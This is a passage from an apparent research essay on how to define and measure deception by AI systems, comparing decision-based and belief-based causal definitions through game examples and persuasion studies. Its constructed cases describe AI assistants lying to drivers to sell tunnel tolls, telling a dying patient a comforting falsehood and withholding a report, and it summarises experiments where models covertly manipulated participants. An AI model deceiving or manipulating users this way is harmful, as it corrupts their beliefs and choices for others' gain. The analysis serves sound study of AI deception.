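| 2023 conditions | Deception | Deception |
| 2022 incentive test | No incentive to deceive | No incentive to deceive |
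| Explicit belief variable | No deception | Deception |

The 2023 conditions classify both cases the same way because T makes the same decision in each and would respond the same way to seeing S's type.

The 2022 test is right about the first version but fails to detect the lie in the second. In both versions, a strong S could still influence T by paying even if T could see S's type, because T would spare S if it paid and attack if it didn't. By this test, S therefore has no incentive to signal its strength, and so none to deceive T about it, which means a liar could pass the test by adding a bribe.

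The 2022 test applies only to Nash equilibria. The first version is an equilibrium if we start the game after the third party has spoken and treat 0.9 as the prior. The second version is not an equilibrium, because both types claim to be strong and a rational T would ignore the claim. But the test fails at the step where T sees S's type, when it no longer matters whether T trusts S's claim, so extending the test to gullible targets would not change the result.

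This is the kind of mixed influence that Ward and colleagues conceded in 2022 they could not separate "without explicitly modelling beliefs".

The proof that truthful policies are best for T also doesn't cover the tribute, because it assumes that S affects T's payoff only through T's decision, and the tribute affects that payoff directly. In the first version, never paying counts as truthful, because T would attack both types whether or not it could tell them apart, and this policy gives T an average of 1.2. Always paying is not truthful, because T would attack a weak S if it could see the type, but this policy gives T 2.

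With a variable for T's credence, we can separate the two kinds of influence. In the first version, the credence is 0.9 whether or not S pays, assuming that T would read nothing into a refusal. In the second, S raises it from 0.3 to 0.9. S does this intentionally, because if T's credence were certain to be 0.9 anyway, paying without lying would serve S just as well. These verdicts depend on how T's credence responds to what S does, which we stipulated here but would have to measure with a real target.

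### Full and partial mediation

McDonald argues in *Essential Structure for Causal Models* that whether a causal model can leave out a variable between a cause and its effect depends on how that variable mediates between the two.

Suppose Suzy throws a rock, the rock hits a window, and the window shatters. The rock's hitting the window fully mediates the throw's effect on the shattering, because once we fix whether the rock hits, whether Suzy threw it makes no difference to whether the window shatters. A variable partially mediates an effect if the cause affects the outcome both through that variable and in some other way.

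McDonald's main example of partial mediation is an assassin who plans to poison a king's coffee but changes her mind. A bodyguard has already put an antidote in the coffee, as he does every morning, and the king survives. In a causal model with only the poison, the antidote and the king's survival, the king survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote. This model has the same structure as a case where two children throw rocks at a window at the same time and either rock alone would have broken it. Each throw seems to be a cause of the shattering, so by the same reasoning the antidote caused the king to survive, even though there was no poison for it to work on.

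To fix this, McDonald adds a variable for whether the antidote neutralises any poison. With the antidote in the coffee, neutralisation depends on whether the assassin adds poison, and the king's survival depends on both the poison and the neutralisation. The new variable therefore partially mediates between the poison and the king's survival. Once this variable is in the model, the antidote no longer counts as a cause of his survival.

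Gallow (2018), in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, gives a rule for when we can safely remove a variable that lies between others. The variable must have only one direct cause and at most one direct effect, and that cause must not also act directly on the effect. Each remaining equation must still be able to produce every value of its variable. We can therefore say that a light switch determines whether a room is lit without mentioning the current or the filament. McDonald goes further and requires a model to include any variable that would partially mediate between two variables already in it.

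In the war game, T's credence would fully mediate between S's decision and T's, so we can leave it out of the model. Now suppose S can either do nothing or both pay T and lie, and we represent this choice with a single variable. S's choice then affects T's decision both through T's credence and through what T gains by sparing S. Because the credence is only a partial mediator here, McDonald's rule requires us to include it. Leaving out belief is therefore harmless when a deceiver influences the target only through belief, but not when the deceiver also pays, threatens, flatters or pressures the target.

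The belief must also be the one that the supposed deception is about. S's report of the flood affects T's decision through a belief about the road, and a threat affects it through a belief about what S will do if T refuses. Both beliefs may be true. Flattery may make T fond of S, and a deadline may leave T no time to think, without changing T's opinion of S's strength.

When S only pays T, the payment doesn't affect T's credence, so the credence doesn't mediate between the payment and the decision. A model without the credence can then correctly explain why T spared S. It is a mistake to conclude that S deceived T because S caused the decision and T happened to have a false belief.

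### Why the rules are disputed

These rules are among the disputed criteria in McDonald's survey. Many philosophers handle cases like the king's coffee by distinguishing normal events from abnormal ones instead of adding a variable. Gallow's own theory uses such a distinction. McDonald objects that there are many competing standards of normality, and that some are human conventions, which should not determine what causes what.

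It is also unclear whether removing a fully mediating variable is always harmless. Gallow argues that most existing theories of causation can give different results when we remove one. On David Lewis's theory, for example, one event causes another if a chain of events connects them and each depends on the one before. Removing a link may leave no such chain in the model. Someone who holds a theory like this can't assume that belief is safe to leave out, even in the war game.

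Another worry is that McDonald's rule requires too many variables. Striking a cue ball sinks the eight ball only if nothing blocks it, so we might seem to need a variable for every possible obstruction. McDonald replies that a variable is required only if it would partially mediate when added on its own. If nothing in the model could block the ball, whether something blocks it does not depend on the shot, so we can leave out the obstruction variable.

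The rule can also be hard to apply, because we may not notice that a variable is missing. McDonald suggests checking a model partly by whether its results match our intuitions, and concedes that this is not ideal. This is a particular problem for a definition of deception that is supposed to run as a program, because we would have to judge whether T was deceived before we could decide whether the model was good enough to settle that question. The tribute case doesn't depend on either rule, however. T's payoffs are enough to show that the 2023 conditions can hold when S has had no effect on T's beliefs about S's strength.

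### Repairing the definition

Requiring that S cause T's belief, the most obvious repair, doesn't help if we still define the belief by the decision. Without the tribute, T would attack whether it saw that S was strong or weak, so it would be an unresponsive target, to which the definition attributes no belief. With the tribute, T counts as believing that S is strong. S's payment therefore causes the belief as defined, even though T's credence stays at 0.9.

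A better repair is to require that S's action make the difference to whether T acts as if φ. To test this, we remove the action and compare what T then does with what T would do in the same situation if it saw that φ was true.

| Case | What we remove | What T does | What T would do on seeing that S was strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff in the war game | The defence | Attacks | Holds back |
| S only pays | The tribute | Attacks | Attacks |
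| S pays and lies | Both | Attacks | Attacks |
| S pays and lies | The lie | Attacks | Spares S |

If the last two columns differ, T no longer acts as if S is strong, so what we removed was causing T to act that way. This gives the right verdict on the bluff and on the case where S only pays tribute. When S both pays and lies, we have to remove only the lie, or we miss the deception. The repair therefore works only if we can tell which part of S's behaviour was meant to mislead.

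A single act can both change T's belief and pay T to spare S. Suppose that S says nothing but sends so much gold that T concludes that only a strong S could afford it. T's credence that S is strong rises from 0.3 to 0.9, and as before T gets 2 if it spares S. There is no separate lie to remove, but we can replace the gold with a payment that isn't evidence of S's strength. If a neutral city offered T the same amount to leave S alone, T's credence would stay at 0.3 and it would attack. T would have spared S if it had seen that S was strong, so the change in T's belief made the difference.

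A tester could run this experiment without measuring anyone's beliefs. The tester would need a substitute that gives T the same reasons to act but no information about φ. Such a substitute is easier to find for a payment than for flattery or pressure.

The repaired condition, even when it works, covers only lies that change the decision. If T had started with a credence of 0.6, it would have expected 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 from attacking, so the tribute alone would have been enough. S's lie would still have made T much more confident of something false, but it would not be deception under the repaired condition.

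Other definitions require the deceiver to cause the belief itself. Alon and colleagues define a deceptive policy as one that knowingly gives the victim a false belief. They measure the false belief first, then separately measure its effect on what the victim does. Thormann (2026) also requires the deceiver's behaviour to cause the false belief, but defines belief so broadly that even a thermostat has beliefs about a few things. A definition can therefore include this causal condition without assuming that T has a sophisticated mind, but S must be able to change T's belief without changing T's payoffs.

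Thormann's condition also covers behaviour that prevents the target from coming to believe the truth. On its own, this would include the tribute, because T would presumably have discovered S's weakness by attacking. We can exclude the tribute by also requiring that S intended to keep T ignorant. S would have had to pay for peace even if T were certain never to learn the truth, so keeping T ignorant was not its reason for paying.

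## People who do not act on what they are told

S can make T much more confident of something false without changing what T does, as when the tribute alone would have secured peace. People may also have nothing to decide, act out of habit, or go along with a claim they doubt. The two kinds of definition often classify such people differently.

In a constructed example, a company that owns a toll tunnel also runs an AI travel assistant. One Monday, the assistant tells five people that the bridge into town is closed all week. It has data showing that the bridge is open, but it wants them to pay for the tunnel. Let φ be the proposition that the bridge is closed.

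### Five drivers

Ruth believes the message, but she works at home and has no reason to go into town. She would stay in whether she saw that the bridge was open or closed, so she is an unresponsive target and the decision-based definition attributes no belief to her. A model with an explicit belief variable classifies her as deceived, which is the better verdict. Suppose her neighbour believes the same message but has to drive into town. The two differ only in their plans for the day, and it would be odd if that determined which of them the assistant had deceived.

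Idris also believes the message and stays at home on Monday, but on Tuesday he has a dentist's appointment and takes the tunnel. A model that covers only Monday treats him like Ruth. We can fix this by adding Tuesday's decision to the model, as long as we know about the appointment. But suppose that on Monday night a friend mentions that she has just driven over the bridge. Idris then takes the bridge on Tuesday, and none of his decisions shows that he spent Monday believing it was closed. An explicit belief variable can have one value on Monday and another on Tuesday, so it can represent his beliefs correctly in both cases.

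Delays like this matter because the effects of a conversation can last. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults discussed politics with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect on their attitudes remained a month later. An experiment that ends with the conversation does not record the decisions people make in the following month.

Marta drives over the bridge to work every day. At breakfast she reads the message that the bridge is closed and believes it, but she turns towards the bridge out of habit before she remembers. The decision-based definition gives different results depending on how we imagine her seeing that the bridge was closed. If she had met a barrier at her usual turning, she would have gone to the tunnel. She actually did what she would have done on seeing that the bridge was open, so the definition implies that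 she believed it was open, which is the opposite of what she thought. If she had only seen the closure on a traffic camera at breakfast, she might have forgotten that too. The definition would then count her as unresponsive and imply that she had no belief about the bridge. An explicit belief variable avoids both results, provided that the model lets both habit and belief affect her decision.

Colin suspects that the assistant just wants to sell him a ticket, and he gives only a 30% chance that the bridge is closed. The tunnel takes ten minutes longer than the bridge, but driving to a closed bridge and back would cost him an hour. By trying the bridge he would expect to lose:

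0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes

So he takes the tunnel. He would have used the bridge if he had seen that it was open, and the decision-based definition therefore implies that he believes it is closed. More accurately, he accepts this for the purpose of choosing a route. If the model has an explicit variable for his belief, his credence that the bridge is closed is 0.3, which nobody would normally call believing it.

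The message still affected him, because without it he would have given a closure perhaps a 2% chance, expected to lose about a minute, and taken the bridge. The assistant earned a toll by making his opinion less accurate. Belief misalignment would give it a positive score of 0.28. People may reasonably disagree about whether that is deception, but if the model includes his credence, they can at least see what they disagree about.

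Yasmin knows who runs the assistant. When she reads that the bridge is closed, she concludes that it is open and drives over it. Both definitions imply that she has a true belief, so the assistant tried to deceive her and failed. But her distrust leaves her open to a double bluff. Suppose the bridge is closed, and somebody who wants her to be late has the assistant tell her so. She sets off for the bridge, falsely believing that it is open. Under both definitions, this is deception through a true statement.

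| Driver | Decision-based definition | Explicit belief variable |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, who has no trip to make | No belief | Believes it is closed |
| Idris, who drives on Tuesday | No belief until Tuesday | Believes it is closed from Monday |
| Marta, who drives from habit | Believes it is open, or no belief | Believes it is closed |
| Colin, who doubts but complies | Believes it is closed | 30% sure that it is closed |
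| Yasmin, who does the opposite | Believes it is open | Believes it is open |

Unlike Yasmin, people sometimes move away from what an AI system tells them because they have misread it. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 people in the US to rate factual claims and opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after reading an AI response. In a surprisingly large number of trials, the rating moved against the AI's position, often because the participant had misread which side the AI was on. A tester who saw only the change in ratings might have attributed it to distrust.

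People also seem to need outside feedback to learn to distrust an advisor. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions with two options, discussed five of them with an advisor, and could then change their answers. Some AI advisors argued for the wrong answer every time in the early conversations. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an advisor with that record persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for one that had always been right. Without feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%, so a record of being wrong did not make the advisor less persuasive. If people know that an advisor is always wrong, it is as useful to them as one that is always right, because with only two options they can pick the other answer.

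### Counting believers in a group

Now suppose that a researcher wants to know how many people the assistant's message convinces, and can observe only who takes the tunnel. She randomly assigns drivers to three groups of 100. In the group that sees proof that the bridge is closed, 70 take the tunnel. In the group that sees proof that it is open, 20 do. In the group that gets the assistant's false message, 60 do. (She would have to test the first group on a day when the bridge really was closed, or else deceive them herself.)

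Under the decision-based definition, whether someone believes φ depends on what they would do in all three situations. Each driver is in only one group, so the researcher never sees all three decisions for any driver. Random assignment makes the groups alike only on average. If all 100 drivers who got the message had instead seen proof of a closure, about 70 of them would have taken the tunnel.

To get further, she needs an assumption. A natural one is that stronger evidence of a closure never makes anyone less likely to take the tunnel. To apply this to all three situations, she has to treat the message as stronger evidence of a closure than seeing the bridge open, but weaker than seeing it closed. The 20 drivers who would take the tunnel even on seeing that the bridge was open would then take it in every situation, and the 30 who would not take it even on seeing a closure would never take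 it. These 50 are unresponsive. The other 50 would take the tunnel if and only if they saw that the bridge was closed.

Of the 60 drivers who take the tunnel after the message, 20 always take it. The other 40 must be responsive drivers who act as if the bridge is closed, so they count as believing φ. The remaining 10 responsive drivers don't take the tunnel and count as believing that φ is false.

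The assumption could easily be wrong. Some drivers might take the tunnel only when the bridge is open, because a closure fills the tunnel with traffic. Others might ignore the state of the bridge but take the tunnel when the assistant suggests it, because the message comes with a convenient payment link. If we allow for such drivers, the same three totals could come from very different mixes of drivers. The table gives the number of drivers with each pattern under the assumption, and in the two most extreme cases without it.

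| Tunnel on seeing it closed? | Tunnel on seeing it open? | Tunnel after the message? | Counts as believing φ? | With the assumption | Fewest believers | Most believers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 40 | 10 | 60 |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Yes | No | No | No, believes it false | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No, unresponsive | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| No | No | No | No, unresponsive | 30 | 0 | 10 |
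| No | No | Yes | No, unresponsive | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| **Total believing φ** | | | | **40** | **10** | **80** |

In each of the last three columns, 70 drivers take the tunnel when they see that the bridge is closed, 20 when they see that it is open, and 60 after the message, so the experiment cannot distinguish the groups in these columns.

Between 10 and 80 drivers count as believing φ. There are at most 80 because every believer either takes the tunnel after the message, as 60 drivers do, or doesn't take it then but would on seeing that the bridge was open, as at most 20 would. To find the minimum, count the drivers who might not believe φ. Thirty would not take the tunnel on seeing a closure, 20 would take it on seeing that the bridge was open, and 40 don't take it after the message. Together these groups include at most 90 of the 100 drivers, and the rest must believe φ.

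A weaker assumption narrows the range somewhat. It is that nobody would take the tunnel only if they saw that the bridge was open, though the message can affect people in any way. There are then between 10 and 50 believers. The upper limit falls to 50 because only 50 drivers are responsive under this assumption. The lower limit stays at 10 because the payment link might still account for 30 of the journeys through the tunnel.

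The researcher also needs a fourth group, which gets no message, to measure the effect of the assistant's message. Suppose 25 of these drivers take the tunnel, and the original assumption also covers hearing nothing, which counts as weaker evidence of a closure than the message. Then 5 drivers already acted as if the bridge was closed, and the message added 35. If 55 take the tunnel instead, the message added only 5, even though the number of believers after the message is still 40.

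We can't infer from this how many people believe φ in the ordinary sense. The 40 believers may include people like Colin, who doubt the message but play safe. The 50 unresponsive drivers may include people like Ruth, and one or two of the 10 who supposedly believe that the bridge is open may be like Marta. Even if better data gave us the exact number of people who satisfy the definition, we still wouldn't know how many the assistant had convinced.

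### Experiments that measured belief and behaviour

Several recent experiments recorded both what people thought and what they did after talking to an AI system. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to UK adults about real petitions on topics such as child poverty, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. The models had instructions to get people to sign without revealing that aim. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic, such as recycling. A participant counted as having signed only after entering a name and email address on a petition website.

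The two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people. The persuasive conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 points in the second. Support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment.

That experiment also compared eight strategies, such as arousing emotion, helping people plan when and how to act, and giving them facts about the issue. Every strategy raised signing by at least 16.2 points, although some had no significant effect on attitudes. Giving facts changed attitudes the most but raised signing the least. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mainly among people who had. Many of those who signed apparently needed prompting rather than a new opinion, so the AI often caused the action without causing the belief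 behind it.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between the effects on attitudes and on signing, but this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. They compared experimental conditions rather than people, with only 15 conditions in the first experiment and 8 in the second. With 15 conditions, the observed correlation of 0.05 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.47 to 0.55, so they could have missed a fairly strong relationship in either direction.

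*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* has more evidence of the opposite pattern, in which people change their beliefs but don't act on them. In the study, 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India considered a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements. Some discussed the choice with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which secretly promoted one side, and the rest read cards that argued for one side. Afterwards, participants could give up some of their bonus to donate to a campaign, put a bonus into their chosen investments, or pay for a trial of their chosen supplement. The campaigns, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants didn't know that until the end.

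The researchers published separate totals for belief and behaviour, but not how many people changed one and not the other. As with the drivers, the totals limit what that number can be. If 57% of a group changed their minds and 11% paid, then at least 46% changed their minds and did not pay. The table applies this calculation to the participants whose AI was explicitly instructed to use manipulative techniques. A belief counts as having moved if the participant switched to the promoted side, or started neutral or on that side and moved at least half the remaining distance to complete agreement.

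| | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief moved, after cards | 40% | 25% | 52% |
| Belief moved, after AI | 53% | 56% | 57% |
| Paid, after cards | 12% | 52% | 10% |
| Paid, after AI | 15% | 62% | 11% |
| Belief moved but did not pay, after AI | at least 38% | unknown | at least 46% |
| Paid but belief did not move, after AI | unknown | at least 6% | unknown |

The AI had its largest effect in finance. The share of participants whose beliefs moved was 31 percentage points higher with the AI than with the cards, and the share who invested was 10 points higher. Among those who began on the other side, the odds of switching were 3.44 times as high with the AI. In health, the odds of switching were 1.42 times as high, but the researchers found no clear effect on paying or on asking to see a health advisor. Participants in India were more likely than the others to commit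 to some action on health and public policy, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

The 46% in health may have believed that the supplement was better. Many people would not give up their bonus for a few days' supply of a supplement even if they had proof that it worked. They are unresponsive, like Ruth, so we can't infer what they think from their refusal to pay. The 6% in finance are not evidence that people act on claims they reject, either. They could invest in whatever mix of funds they had chosen, so the 6% would include someone who ignored the AI and followed their own judgment.

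People can also be impressed by an AI system without doing anything differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first talked to ChatGPT, some to another participant and some to nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisors. Participants found the AI's advice much more convincing than the human advice, by 0.91 standard deviations, and rated the AI more trustworthy by a similar margin. Yet they gave the charity an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

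Maier and colleagues asked people what they thought of the advice and the advisor, not whether they believed any particular claim about the charity, so their finding is not quite a case of people believing something and failing to act on it. When advisors named a sum, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90, so someone who trusted the AI more had no reason to give a different amount from someone who had asked a person.

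We cannot tell from any of the three studies how many participants had beliefs under the decision-based definition. That would require extra groups who saw proof that a claim was true or that it was false, and the studies would have to measure decisions that depend on the claim. Asking to see a financial advisor, for instance, is sensible whichever fund is better. The studies do show that people's actions and changes in their stated opinions are poor guides to each other.

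### The case for testing the decision

This is a good reason to measure behaviour directly when behaviour is what we care about. A researcher who had recorded only attitudes in the petition experiments would have picked the fact-giving strategy as the most persuasive, even though it produced the fewest signatures. A regulator who wants to know whether an AI system is leading people to hand over their savings has to track the savings, because people's stated opinions could overstate or understate the effect.

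European law takes a similar approach. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, as Starace and colleagues summarise it. The distortion has to lead people to a decision that they would not otherwise have made. This is a comparison between what people did and what they would have done, much like the one in the decision-based definition. Ruth's false belief would not be enough, because it changed nothing that she did. Colin's doubts would not put him outside the ban, because he did change his route. (In practice, the ban would protect none of the five drivers, since a toll and a ten-minute delay are hardly significant harm.)

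There are sound reasons for a law to work this way. A ban on every false impression an AI system creates would cover a huge number of trivial cases, and courts would have to decide what people had been thinking, whereas purchases and signatures leave records. The Act also exempts research and development before a system reaches the market, so researchers can study deceptive systems that nobody could lawfully sell.

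But the Act has one condition for the technique, which may be deceptive, and another for its effect on behaviour, so it does not treat a changed decision as proof of a false belief. A company that changed people's decisions by paying them would meet the condition on behaviour without using a deceptive technique. The decision-based definition has no separate condition for the technique, which is why it wrongly counts S's tribute as deception. The Act is therefore a good precedent for using behaviour to decide which deceptions to ban, but not for using it to determine what people believe.

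The definition in *AI deception* is an intermediate case, because it has a belief variable but also requires a rational action that could benefit the signaller. Idris would qualify, because the benefit to the signaller can come later. Ruth would not, because she does nothing that could benefit the tunnel company. Marta would not either, because it is not rational to turn towards a bridge she believes is closed. Adding a belief variable is therefore not enough to get these cases right if the definition also requires an action.

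### Misled without acting

Suppose a man in a hospice asks an AI assistant about the youth club he founded. The club shut down last year, but the assistant tells him it is thriving, because its developers trained it to keep patients cheerful. He believes the assistant and dies that night. None of his remaining decisions depended on the club, and he was happier than if he had known the truth. It still seems clear that the assistant deceived him, and many people would think it wronged him.

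A defender of the decision-based definition might reply that the man would have behaved differently if he had seen the club's locked doors. He might have wept, or said something bitter to the nurse. If we include those reactions in the model, the definition attributes the false belief to him. That works for this man, but the answer would then depend on whether he had the strength to react or anyone to talk to. He could have had the same false belief if he was alone and too weak to speak.

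*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* distinguishes outcome harm, which depends on how the person's beliefs, behaviour and interests are affected, from process harm, which comes from trying to bypass someone's reasoning. On this view, manipulation always involves process harm, even when it fails, and deception is a special case of manipulation. The man in the hospice may have suffered no outcome harm, but the assistant did not respect his ability to think about his own life's work.

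On this view, the attempt itself is wrong, so the assistant wronged Yasmin too. It treated her exactly as it treated Ruth, and only her suspicion protected her. But Ruth seems to have a further complaint, because the assistant gave her a false belief. Colin has another, because he paid an unnecessary toll. Asking only whether the deception succeeded misses these differences, because the assistant could succeed in two ways, by convincing people and by getting them into the tunnel. With Ruth and Marta it managed only the first, and with Colin mainly the second.

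Some deceivers aren't trying to influence anyone's decisions. A man who falsely tells a stranger on a train that he once played professional football may want only her admiration. If she believes him, he has deceived her, but the decision-based definition doesn't count this as deception, or even as an attempt, because he didn't mean to influence any decision.

People who test AI systems can often measure attempts to manipulate people more easily than the results, and the attempts can reveal differences that the results don't. In the public policy conversations, Gemini used manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in 30.3% of its responses when instructed to do so, and in 8.8% when instructed only to persuade people without deceiving them. The two versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their beliefs, signed petitions or donated, so a tester who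 looked only at the participants would have missed the difference in the model's behavior.

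## How much a decision, a bet or an answer reveals

The unresponsive drivers would have taken the same route whatever they saw, so we could infer nothing about their beliefs from where they drove. We can infer more from a responsive target's decision, but how much depends on what the target stands to gain or lose.

### Changing the stakes

In a constructed variation on the war game, T gets G for attacking a weak S, loses 1 by attacking a strong one, and gets 0 for holding back. T's credence that S is strong is 0.9, so by attacking it expects:

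0.1 × G − 0.9 × 1

This is positive only if G is more than 9. For any prize above 0, T would hold back if it saw that S was strong and attack if it saw that S was weak.

| G | What T expects from attacking | What T does | What T believes under the decision-based definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.1 | Holds back | S is strong |
| 10 | 0.1 | Attacks | S is weak |

In both rows, T is 90% sure that S is strong. Only the prize differs, but under the definition T holds opposite beliefs in the two rows. Suppose that S is weak and raised T's credence to 0.9 by lying. The lie had the same effect on T's credence in both cases, yet if T attacks for a prize of 10, T counts as correctly believing that S is weak.

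Small prizes have the reverse effect. If G is 0.1 and T thinks there is a 10% chance that S is strong, T's expected payoff from attacking is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 1 = −0.01, so T does not attack. The definition then implies that T believes S is strong, although T thinks S is nine times as likely to be weak as strong.

More generally, if T's credence that S is strong is p, it attacks when:

p < G / (G + 1)

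One decision reveals only which side of this threshold T's credence is on. If T holds back when G is 8, its credence is at least 0.889. If it attacks when G is 10, its credence is at most 0.909. Seeing both decisions would narrow its credence to between those two values, but a real target usually faces only one set of stakes.

Some philosophers think that belief depends on the stakes, so that someone who is 90% sure of a claim may believe it when little depends on it but not when a mistake would be disastrous. A defender of the definition could use this view to explain why T stops believing that S is strong when the prize rises. It is much harder to explain why T would start believing that S is weak, because T still considers that unlikely.

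### Ignorance and false belief

The 2022 definition has a related problem in the game where an AI system can withhold an unread intelligence report to stop a commander from launching. The commander gains 1 if she launches when the report predicts an attack or holds fire when it predicts none, and loses 1 otherwise. If an attack is more likely than not, she would launch without the report, so the AI system delivers the report in case it predicts no attack.

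Suppose instead that the chance of an attack is 0.3, so the AI system withholds the report. The commander then expects 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4 from holding fire and −0.4 from launching. She rightly holds fire, yet under the 2022 definition the AI system has an incentive to deceive her.

She has a complaint, because with the report she would have got 1 every time. But she has no false belief, since she correctly thinks there is a 30% chance that the report predicts an attack.

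Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very general and suggest a way to narrow it. They distinguish a truthful agent, which accurately signals the facts, from an honest one, which accurately signals its own beliefs. The 2022 definition is based on truthfulness. One based on honesty would exclude this case, because the AI system doesn't know what is in the report. They warn that honesty gives weaker assurance, since a system might satisfy some definitions of honesty by manipulating its own beliefs.

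This proposal gets the case right for the wrong reason, because it depends on what the AI system knows rather than on what the commander believes. Suppose the AI system reads every report and withholds it, whatever it predicts. An honesty standard would no longer excuse the AI system, but the commander would still give an attack a 30% chance and have no false belief.

The 2023 definition doesn't exclude the case either, because all three of its conditions for deception hold. Suppose the report predicts an attack, and let φ be the proposition that the report predicts no attack. The commander acts as she would if she saw that φ was true, and would have launched if she saw that it was false, so she counts as falsely believing φ. The AI system does not believe φ, because it does exactly what it would do if it knew that φ was false. And it withheld the report to stop her from launching.

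If we give the commander a credence variable, we can distinguish ignorance from error. Her credence in an attack stays at 0.3 when the AI system withholds the report. If it had falsely told her that the report predicted no attack, and she had believed it, her credence would have fallen close to 0. She holds fire in both cases, so we cannot tell from her decision alone whether the AI system lied to her or withheld the report.

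A third option can help, as the scout did in the war game. Suppose the commander can also put her forces on alert, which is worth 0.5 to her whatever the report predicts. She chooses this over holding fire, and because she is acting on neither proposition, she counts as believing neither. But if an alert is worth only 0.3, she holds fire and again counts as believing that no attack is coming. The definition therefore captures her ignorance only if the alert is worth enough to her.

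### Choices that fit different beliefs

So far we have assumed that we know the target's payoffs. With a real target we would have to work them out too, and the same choices can fit different combinations of credences and payoffs. Here are two hypothetical targets, each of which gets 0 for holding back.

| | First target | Second target |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that S is weak | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Credence that S is strong | 0.9 | 0.5 |
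| Payoff for attacking a weak S | 1 | 0.2 |
| Payoff for attacking a strong S | −1 | −1.8 |
| What it expects from attacking | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The first target is fairly sure that S is strong, with a credence of 0.9. The second has no idea, with a credence of 0.5, but would suffer badly from a defeat. Both hold back, and giving them more options wouldn't help us tell them apart. For every option, the second target's payoff is the first's multiplied by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 if S is weak and by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 if S is strong. This exactly cancels the difference in their credences, so both targets expect the same payoff from each option and always make the same choice.

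*Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) explains that any credence strictly between 0 and 1 can represent the same preferences once we adjust the payoffs, so economists who want to recover beliefs have had to collect data beyond choices among acts.

The usual way to avoid this is to assume that an outcome is worth the same to a person whatever the state of the world. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, we can represent them with a single set of probabilities, but that set is unique only under this assumption. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, and separately the economist Edi Karni, have pointed out that the probabilities in the theorem may therefore differ from what the person believes.

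A constructed example shows how the assumption can fail. A farmer thinks there is a 10% chance of a drought. A drought would ruin her crop and leave her so poor that an extra pound would be worth nine times as much to her as in a normal year. She would pay up to 50p for a ticket that pays £1 in a drought, because her expected gain and loss at that price are equal:

0.1 × 9 × 0.5 = 0.9 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.45

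Someone who thought a drought was as likely as not, and who valued money the same with or without one, would pay the same price. If we described the farmer's outcomes more fully, as a pound after a good harvest and a pound after a ruined one, we would have to observe how she values a pound after a good harvest during a drought, which nobody can offer her.

We can't always tell from a person's choices whether the value they place on outcomes depends on the state. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* compares ways of deriving probabilities when it might. One of these gives a unique answer, but that answer can differ from the standard method's even when the person's preferences appear not to depend on the state.

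The same problem arises when people have to predict each other. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) discusses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects. After a rejection, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists had taken this as evidence that proposers care about fairness. Manski considers six types of proposer, combining two possible aims with three possible expectations about how the other player will respond. With $12 to divide, they would make the following offers.

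| How the proposer thinks the chance of acceptance rises with the offer | Wants the most money | Cares equally about both players |
|---|---|---|
| From 50% at $0 to 100% at $6 | $3 | $6 |
| From 0% at $0 to 100% at $6 | $6 | $6 |
| From 0% at $0 to 100% at $12 | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six types offer $6. An experimenter who sees that offer can't tell whether the proposer is fair or selfish, and can't tell which of the three expectations the proposer has.

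Economists have often dealt with this by assuming that people's expectations are correct, which leaves only their preferences to infer. Manski finds the assumption implausible even in ordinary cases, because people trying to learn about the world face the same difficulties as the economists who study them. In research on deception, the assumption would be self-defeating because it rules out credences that someone else has distorted.

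### What the decision-based definition avoids

The decision-based definition avoids this problem because it doesn't require working out how likely T thinks anything is. It only compares the decision T makes without an observation with the decisions T would make after seeing whether S is strong or weak. When T sees that S is strong, only its payoffs against a strong S matter, and multiplying all of them by 1.8 doesn't change which option is best. The same applies when T sees that S is weak. Our two targets would therefore make the same decision as each other after each observation and without one, so the definition gives the same result for both.

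This helps a tester, who doesn't have to know how T values each outcome. But the definition ignores how confident T is, which may be what we want to know. Both targets count as believing that S is strong, although one is 90% sure of it and the other thinks it no more likely than not.

We need some other source of information to infer an explicit belief variable. Inverse planning relies on assumptions about what the target wants, such as how much Usman values the keyboard. Another approach is to add a decision whose payoffs we choose.

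### Paying for an accurate report

Suppose that a neutral city asks T how likely it is that S is strong and pays T according to how accurate its report turns out to be. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a report of r earns:

1 − (1 − r)² if S is strong

1 − r² if S is weak

If T's credence is p, it expects to earn:

p × [1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p) × (1 − r²) = 1 − p + 2pr − r²

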